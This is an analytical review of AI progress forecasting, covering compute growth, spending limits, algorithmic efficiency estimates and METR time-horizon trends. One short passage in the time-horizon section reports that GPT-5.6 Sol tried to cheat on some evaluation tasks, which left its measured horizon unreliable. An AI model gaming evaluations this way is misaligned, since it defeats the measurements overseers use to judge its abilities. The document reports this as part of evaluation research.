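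The one known break in the pattern is GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had previously increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that scaling could return strongly, because available compute has grown relative to the size of training runs.

Chip sales are easier to observe. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's quadrupled.

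Single sites have grown about as fast. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the same pace, the largest site would have about 6 million by January 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million. For the trend to last, another site would have to overtake Hyperion.

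### Run length, chip supply and power

The length of training runs is likely to stop growing first. A developer who starts a run earlier gets more computing time but commits to older chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the result of a run of length T that must end on a given date is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and hardware improves by a factor of 1.35, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI reports the same figure and expects frontier runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

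If runs then stay at that length, and developers do not add chips faster to compensate, growth in training compute falls from a factor of 5 a year to about 3.6. Developers would reach the limit sooner if algorithms improved faster. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold each year, no run should last longer than about four and a half months.

A company's computing power can also grow faster than the industry's for only a limited time. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's supply tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the industry's rate, unless the industry sped up. If chips improved 1.49 times a year, quadrupling the industry's new capacity each year would require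 about 2.7 times as much spending every year.

The supply of electricity has so far kept up with the growth of AI computing. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. By January 2026, AI's power capacity worldwide was comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months and the record computing capacity every seven months, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

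Construction times and investor caution may slow the growth of computing power before electricity runs short. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies have to commit in 2026 to much of the capacity they want in 2028. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger projects take longer to build and that investors, unsure of the returns, will want each round of products to earn money before they pay for the next.

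Training compute still has room to grow for several years. If it grows 5 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, a training run at the start of 2030 would use about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 3.6 times a year, it would use about 1.6 × 10²⁹. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that chip production would allow a run of between 10²⁹ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2030. Both projections fall within that range, with the slower one near the bottom.

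Training data could run short as well. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a frontier model of 2031 will have a fifteenth of the data it needs. It also projects that the model will use only 11 times the pretraining compute of one from 2028, which means compute would grow by a factor of 2.2 each year.

### Training, experiments and inference

A company's total compute is a poor guide to its training compute, because most of it is used for other work. Epoch AI broke down OpenAI's 2024 cloud spending using figures the company had shown investors. About $5 billion went to research and development and $1.8 billion to inference, which means running finished models. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released, using cluster size and run length for GPT-4.5 and estimated FLOP for the others. These runs cost about $500 million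 in total, or roughly 10% of the research and development spending. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

The investor figures included projections for the last quarter of 2024, but OpenAI is not the only company with a low share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, applied much the same method to two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. They found that final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher than their share of the money.

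The split between research and inference also changes. Research took nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but only about half of its compute in 2025. If total compute quadrupled while the research share fell from three quarters to a half, research compute grew only about 2.7 times. A modeller who assumed that training compute grew as fast as total compute would have overestimated its growth considerably.

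Models of AI progress differ in which kind of compute they focus on. Cotra's requirement covers only training compute. In models of automated research, experimental compute matters most, because a shortage can hold back AI researchers however many there are. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will shift its chips towards research until experiments take 35% of its compute, synthetic data 20% and training runs 20%. Such a company can speed up one activity without buying more chips, but only by slowing another.

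The speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips often limits how fast it can run a model, so FLOP are the wrong unit for measuring inference capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year when both speeds are taken into account, compared with 2.6 for computing capacity alone. Counting only FLOP therefore understates the growth in how much AI work the world's chips can do.

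### How a slowdown would delay longer tasks

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker calculate what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations:

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

growth of algorithmic efficiency = r × growth of experimental compute

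If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon grows at γ × (1 + r) times that rate. Here γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, and r is the return to research, with experimental compute as the only research effort. All growth rates are logarithmic, so doubling each year counts as half as fast as quadrupling.

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and cites a value of about 0.95 for r at OpenAI. With those numbers, if compute quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubled every year, the time horizon would double every 14 months.

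The proportional slowdown depends on γ staying constant as systems grow. The paper tests this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training compute. A single slope for all the models explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction for models with too little training data for their size. But two families are a small sample, and the line flattened slightly at the top.

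The authors reconstructed OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and based their forecast of its future growth on company projections that the press reported in September 2025. Those projections show growth continuing at about the old rate until 2028 and then slowing. Under this forecast, models reach a time horizon of one month at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they reach it seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is greater for longer time horizons and higher success rates because more of the compute growth they require comes after 2028.

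The delay gets longer if the flattening is real. When the authors let γ fall with scale, a one-week time horizon at 50% success came seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers as an input made less difference. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the trend, METR predicted a milder slowdown. Its researchers thought that limits on compute would slow the growth of the time horizon somewhat and that companies would partly compensate by investing more in algorithms. Companies can't compensate this way in the later model because it leaves out research labour, so its projected delays apply only while compute is what limits progress. The slowdown is projected for 2028, so nobody can check it yet. In 2026 OpenAI was still planning to triple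 its spending on compute, to about $50 billion.

### A ceiling set by economic output

Spending cannot outgrow the world economy forever. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, though not all of it on AI. Epoch AI expects AI investment by these and other companies to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. It estimates that the largest cloud companies' investment usually grows about 70% a year.

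The table assumes that world output is $110 trillion, which fits Epoch AI's percentage, and that it grows by 5% a year including inflation. If spending grows by 70% a year, its share of output rises by a factor of 1.7 / 1.05, or about 1.62, each year.

| Spending in 2026 | Yearly growth | Years until 1% of world output | Years until 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI investment, $1 trillion | 70% | 0.2 | 5.0 |
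| All AI investment, $1 trillion | 84% | 0.2 | 4.3 |
| All AI investment, $1 trillion | 40% | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| Four companies, $730 billion | 70% | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Four companies, $730 billion | 84% | 0.7 | 4.8 |

Spending therefore reaches 1% almost immediately, and would reach 10% in about 2031 if it kept growing at its 2026 rate. Cotra's 1% ceiling instead compares the cost of a single training run with US output. Today that ceiling would be about $330 billion, a third of all AI investment. But if a run cost $500 million in 2024 and the cost kept multiplying by 3.5 each year, it would reach her ceiling around 2030, about twelve years earlier than she assumed.

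One reason to expect a spending ceiling well below 10% of world output is that big technology companies are investing more cash than they generate. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after investment in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing those results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their cash flow would cover. Further growth therefore depends on lenders and shareholders, who can refuse to fund it. By 2031, 10% of world output would be about $14 trillion a year,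 and AI products would have to earn enough to justify spending that much.

However, a limit of 1% on total spending already looks too low. The four companies' combined spending plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, and Microsoft made its only cut, of $5 billion, because its suppliers delivered late. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, about three times its figure for 2026. Revenue is also growing, with Anthropic's annualised revenue rising from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If AI raises economic output substantially, as it can in *GATE*, the same percentage of it also pays for far more chips.

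That last argument works only if the extra output arrives in time. Without it, spending would have to slow sharply by about 2031, and the companies' cash positions suggest that it will slow earlier. A forecast that extends fivefold annual growth into the 2030s therefore assumes that AI will by then have begun to transform the economy. Even if spending only kept pace with world output, the computing capacity added each year would still grow about 1.6 times annually, provided chips continued to improve at their recent rate.

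## How fast do algorithms improve, and what drives the improvement?

A developer with a fixed supply of chips can still build better systems by finding better algorithms. Most published models represent this with one number, the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's low value for it was the main reason she forecast a late date. Researchers can't count algorithms as they count chips, so they estimate the number as the part of improved performance that extra compute does not explain. Economists measure technological progress similarly, as the growth in output that labour and capital do not explain.

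Suppose a system scores 1.0 on some scale of ability, and a year later its successor uses four times the training compute and scores 1.5. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, a researcher has to know how much the score would have risen with more compute and the same algorithms. Let k be the rise in the score for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If k is 0.17, the extra compute accounts for 0.17 × ln 4, or 0.236 points, and better algorithms account for the other 0.264. With the old algorithms, scoring 1.5 would have taken e^(0.264/0.17), or about 4.7, times as much compute as the successor used, so algorithmic efficiency has grown about 4.7 times.

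The result is very sensitive to the slope k. The same two systems imply growth of 2.4 times with a slope of 0.22 and 16 times with a slope of 0.12. With a lower slope, algorithms account for more of the gain, and each point of that gain is equivalent to more compute.

### What the estimates measure

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law:

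prediction error = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

"Algorithmic progress in language models" relates a model's error to its number of parameters, the amount of training text, and a minimum error that no model can avoid. It lets each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, as if better algorithms had enlarged the network and its training data. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to compute becoming 2.8 times as effective each year, within a range of 1.8 to 5.3, and later papers round the figure to 3. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement over the period than algorithms did.

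This estimate covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out everything developers do afterwards, such as fine-tuning the model or getting it to reason step by step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures ability more broadly, combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

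The slope k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three families that Meta released: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Members of a family share their algorithms and data, so differences in ability should come from compute. The average slope, 0.168, implies that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 6 a year. But each family has only four members, and the estimates vary widely. The slope from LLaMA 2 gives a factor of 4 a year, and the slope from LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

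Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method, looking for later models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute. The compute required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, depending on the level of ability, with a median of about 10. They consider this method less reliable. In one of their examples, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace lasted a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

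A similar problem had already appeared in image recognition. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reported in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that the compute needed to classify 60% of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every three weeks. At the time, 88% was close to the best any system could do, and near that limit a few recent improvements largely determine the measured rate.

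Catching up with an existing system is also easier than advancing the frontier. A follower can use *distillation*, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower's training compute then excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, so its training looks more efficient than it was. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, although developers often don't disclose which models they distilled.

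The highest recent estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year across the whole development process, from pretraining to the finished system. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attributes this estimate to Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who made it in February 2026. It also lists a 3.5-fold estimate for the same process by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker.

| Source | What it measures | Growth per year | Range |
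|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining: compute needed for a given error in predicting text | 2.8 | 1.8–5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, slope from model families | Compute needed for a given score across benchmarks | 6 | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, slope from all models together | The same | 2.7–3.5 | 1.1–6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct comparison | Catching up with a level of ability that already exists | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
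| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Whole development process | 3.5 | – |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Whole development process | 10 | – |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining: experiments, extrapolated to the compute of 2023 | 2.1 | – |

The figures of 3 and 10 conflict less than they seem to, because the lower one excludes improvements made after pretraining. An Epoch AI estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues puts the gain from reasoning models alone at the equivalent of about 10 times as much pretraining compute, though these models cost much more to run. Forecasts of what finished systems can do need an estimate that covers both pretraining and later improvements, and the evidence only narrows that estimate to between about 3 and 10.

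This range matters more if growth in compute slows. If training compute grows fivefold each year, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes about 2.6 years at the low end of the range and 1.8 years at the high end. If training compute stops growing, the same increase takes 6.3 years at the low end and 3 years at the high end. The second calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without more compute, which is doubtful.

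### Selection bias

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) uses the 2024 paper to explain a more basic weakness of estimates from past models. The 2024 paper's equation assumes that all models released at the same time have equally good algorithms, so Anthropic, xAI and a university laboratory would all have had equally good algorithms in 2025. In reality, the quality of algorithms differs between developers, and a company decides how much data and compute to use after seeing how its algorithms perform in small experiments.

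The error can make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low or too high. If the companies with the best algorithms also do the largest training runs, the calculation counts gains from algorithms as gains from compute, and the estimate is too low. But a company with much better algorithms may be able to beat its rivals with a modest run and have no reason to pay for a bigger one, in which case the estimate is too high.

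Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, assuming that data efficiency really improved by 45% a year. The method estimated progress of only 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much quality varies between companies, which Whitfill had to assume.

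Some evidence suggests that the 2024 paper's estimate of the rate of progress is too high. The exponent β, which describes how quickly more data reduces the error, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but the paper found about 0.04. The estimated rate has this exponent in its denominator, so Whitfill calculates that it could be about nine times too high. These rates are logarithmic, so dividing by nine would turn a yearly tripling of efficiency into growth of about 13% a year.

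A correction that large needs better support than one comparison of exponents. Whitfill calls it a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already attributed their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

Their 2025 method also avoids much of the problem, although they did not present it as a reply. The algorithms stay the same within a family, so a link between compute and hidden quality cannot distort the slope. The 2025 paper also includes a regression on compute and release date, which has the weakness Whitfill described. The regression gives growth of 20 times a year, compared with 6 times from the family slopes. On a logarithmic scale its rate is about 1.7 times as high, a difference in the direction Whitfill suspected but much smaller than a factor of nine. The confidence intervals overlap, so even this difference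 may be due to chance.

### Which inventions produced the gains?

Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers set the algorithms or the compute themselves. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments to find the sources of past gains. The 2024 estimate implies that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain one invention at a time.

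The experiments started with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Each experiment replaced one modern component with an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same prediction error. The components included the normalisation of signals inside the network, the way it represents word order, and the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

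The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them, including the saving from replacing the LSTM (the standard network before the Transformer), predicted a total gain of 21.7 times, but the researchers measured a gain of 7.9 times when they combined the changes. They then included published estimates for three things they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and *mixture-of-experts* networks, which use only some of their parameters for each word. This brought the total to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

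Gundlach and colleagues suspected that some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. They trained LSTMs, modern Transformers and "retro" Transformers without four of the main improvements made since 2017, each in a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. For each type they measured how quickly the avoidable part of the error shrank as training compute, T, increased:

| Network | Avoidable error is proportional to |
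|---|---|
| LSTM | T^−0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | T^−0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | T^−0.093 |

The two Transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements since 2017 save roughly the same proportion of compute at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly with compute, so the Transformer's advantage over it grows with scale. With these exponents, the factor by which a modern Transformer saves compute over the LSTM is proportional to T^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about T^0.39, where T is the Transformer's training compute. Each tenfold increase in T multiplies the saving by about 2.4. In the experiments, the saving rose from 7.9 times at an easy error threshold to 29 times at a harder one.

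The other scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and training text should grow in equal proportion, which is known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this change rather than measuring it. They assumed that developers had followed the older rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

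They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute saving in 2023 | Share of total gain (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

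Two changes account for 88% of the extrapolated gain. The total gain equals growth of 2.1 times a year and falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, errors in the extrapolation or many small inventions could explain the shortfall.

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the gain over the whole period may have been only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. That is less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* attributes somewhat higher rates to the same research, 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, but the gap between the scales is similar.

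The total gain is much less certain than the finding that a few changes account for most of it. The largest Transformer in the experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers nearly five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, with the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, moves the total to anywhere between 485 and 35,860 times. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the logarithmic gain in every variation the researchers tried.

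The LSTM results are a weak point, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings might have reduced the LSTM's disadvantage by making its error fall faster. Earlier studies of other architectures often found little difference in scaling exponents, although one study of speech models found the same advantage for Transformers over LSTMs.

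### Would algorithms keep improving without more compute?

If an invention saves more compute at larger scales, measured efficiency can rise for years without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers whose training compute grows 4.1 times a year. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise relative to ordinary Transformers, because mixture-of-experts halves the compute needed at every scale. A growth rate for algorithmic efficiency therefore means little without a stated baseline.

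For a forecaster, the important question is what better algorithms would achieve if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares two formulas for AI ability, C, in terms of algorithmic efficiency, A, and training compute, T:

C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

The first is the usual definition of effective compute. The second is a deliberately extreme case of scale dependence, in which better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to use them.

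| A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If A and T both start at 1, a hundredfold improvement in algorithms multiplies ability by 100 under the first formula and leaves it unchanged under the second. When A and T both reach 100, the two formulas agree again. Algorithms and compute have grown together for more than a decade, so it is hard to tell from past data which formula is more accurate. In 2024, Ho and colleagues tried versions of their scaling law in which the exponents could change, and most of these predicted the results of other models nearly as well as their preferred version. Their 2025 data did not settle the question either. At fixed levels of compute between about 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, ability rose at very different rates, with no clear trend towards faster gains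 at higher levels.

If the first formula is right, millions of AI researchers who improved only algorithms could raise ability enormously on existing chips. If the second is right, their discoveries would be of little use until somebody built more data centres, and a slowdown in compute would also slow the gains from algorithms. Most models multiply A by T, so they assume that better software can improve AI without more compute.

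*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive evidence against the first formula. That is too strong for an extrapolation from networks of 29 million parameters. Even if past progress did favour large scales, the reason may have been, as the paper itself suggests, that developers expected to have more compute every year and so looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that improve small training runs, as academic laboratories already do.

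The same paper contains evidence against the extreme formula. It reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year for a fixed level of performance that is now modest. Under the second formula, better algorithms could reduce the training time only until A caught up with T, so either the limit was still far away in 2019 or the formula is too pessimistic. The paper does not break the gain down, but the gain is much larger than the small-scale experiments suggest. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should assume that algorithmic progress will slow too, but probably not stop.

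### Is algorithmic progress mostly better data?

In an August 2025 blog post cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Beren Millidge argued that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". In this view, developers get more from each FLOP mainly because they train on better data. They filter web text more carefully before pretraining and spend large sums on data for the later stages of training.

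For pretraining up to 2023, the available measurements do not support the claim that better data caused most of the gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets by Jeffrey Li and others, who claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own new dataset. Most of the older web datasets in that comparison were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 3 is about 11% of the 22,000-fold gain since 2012, and a factor of 10 is about 23%.

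This reply has limits. Gundlach and colleagues did not themselves test datasets, which are hard to compare because a model's prediction error depends on the text it has to predict. They also acknowledge research suggesting that carefully selecting data can change how quickly error falls with scale. If so, a comparison at one scale would understate what better data contributes to larger training runs, just as small experiments understated the Transformer's advantage.

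Their account also stops in 2023, and Millidge's claim is more plausible for the years since. Developers now train models extensively on *reinforcement learning environments*, sets of practice tasks that reward successful answers. The benchmark-based estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year includes gains from better data, but nobody has measured how large those gains are.

What drives the improvement affects what AI researchers could speed up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that filtering pretraining data is probably a one-time gain, since a developer can remove the bad text only once. But companies can keep producing more data for later training, and AI systems could help design the practice tasks.

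## Can trends in measured ability be extended to a date?

A forecaster can extend the trend in what finished AI systems can do without knowing how much of AI's progress comes from chips and how much from algorithms. This requires a measure of ability that stays useful for years, and most tests don't stay useful that long. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. METR's time horizon uses human working time as its unit, so the scale has no upper limit, but METR can measure only as far as its longest tasks allow.

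### From timed tasks to a trend

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR began with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer tasks, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster, takes about eight hours. METR collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours, and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had no usable human times, so researchers estimated the length.

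Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, and the system usually finishes them much faster than a person.

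METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. In the original paper, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR trusts this slope more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every system's horizon together, with little effect on the slope.

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
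|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | – |

The values from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. They predate a correction that METR made in March 2026, which the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes. Before the correction, the fitting procedure penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong system succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, and a flatter curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

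### Where the measurements stop working

Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the suite could measure, so its horizon depends heavily on how the analyst treats the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the horizon as if the system had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical system is better than the real one. The real system's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which kept it above 50% out to longer tasks.

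Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cuts the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The times humans need to complete the tasks are also uncertain. Only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more have measured times, and because the times are noisy, the tasks listed as longest probably take less time than listed. METR thinks that correcting for this could lower the horizons of the strongest systems by around 30%, but it cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

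The enlarged suite was nearly saturated, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat on some of the tasks. METR (2026) got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR does not regard any of these values as robust.

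### From 12 hours to a working month

METR extended its time-horizon trend to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. A new employee often starts to be useful after about a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn the background to a job, in addition to doing isolated tasks. The original paper's central estimate for when systems would reach this horizon was mid-2029.

The projected date depends mostly on which period's growth rate continues. On the enlarged suite, the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019 (using the old values for the earliest systems), every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. It is multiplied by 3.6 each year at the slowest of these rates and by 17 at the fastest. Growing from 12 hours to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. The table starts from February 2026 and includes the same calculation for an 80% success rate, starting from Claude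 Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The four-month doubling time in the table is a round figure close to the rate since 2023.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 80% horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months: January 2027 | 21 months: November 2027 |
| Four months | 15 months: May 2027 | 29 months: mid-2028 |
| 196 days | Two years: February 2028 | 3.8 years: December 2029 |

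Errors in the starting point change the projected date less than errors in the slope. Starting from 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 12 hours delays the 50% date by two months at the fastest rate and five at the slowest. Unreliable recent values therefore don't invalidate the extrapolation, as long as the slope is right.

The evidence for the fastest slope is weak. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite, and estimates for individual systems also changed between the two suites, with GPT-5's horizon rising by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading systems' horizons fell for much of 2025.

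Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* links the acceleration to rapid growth in spending on reinforcement learning and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute. A developer can raise that share from almost nothing only once. The 196-day rate is based on the most years of data, but doublings since 2024 have been faster on average, so a date between the two extremes seems more reasonable than either.

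### What AI 2027 added to the trend

A month-long horizon is still a measurement on METR's tasks, so a forecaster has to decide what horizon would mean that AI can do a real job. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) made that step explicit in *Timelines Forecast*, which they wrote with forecasters from FutureSearch to support AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Their milestone is the *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its compute.

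Their simpler method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to handle real projects that take the best people six months. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's suite, because its tasks are tidier than real work and ordinary professionals set the times. Nikola Jurkovic required only a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

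| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Required 80% horizon | 10 working years | 1.5 working months |
| Doublings from 15 minutes | 16.3 | 10 |
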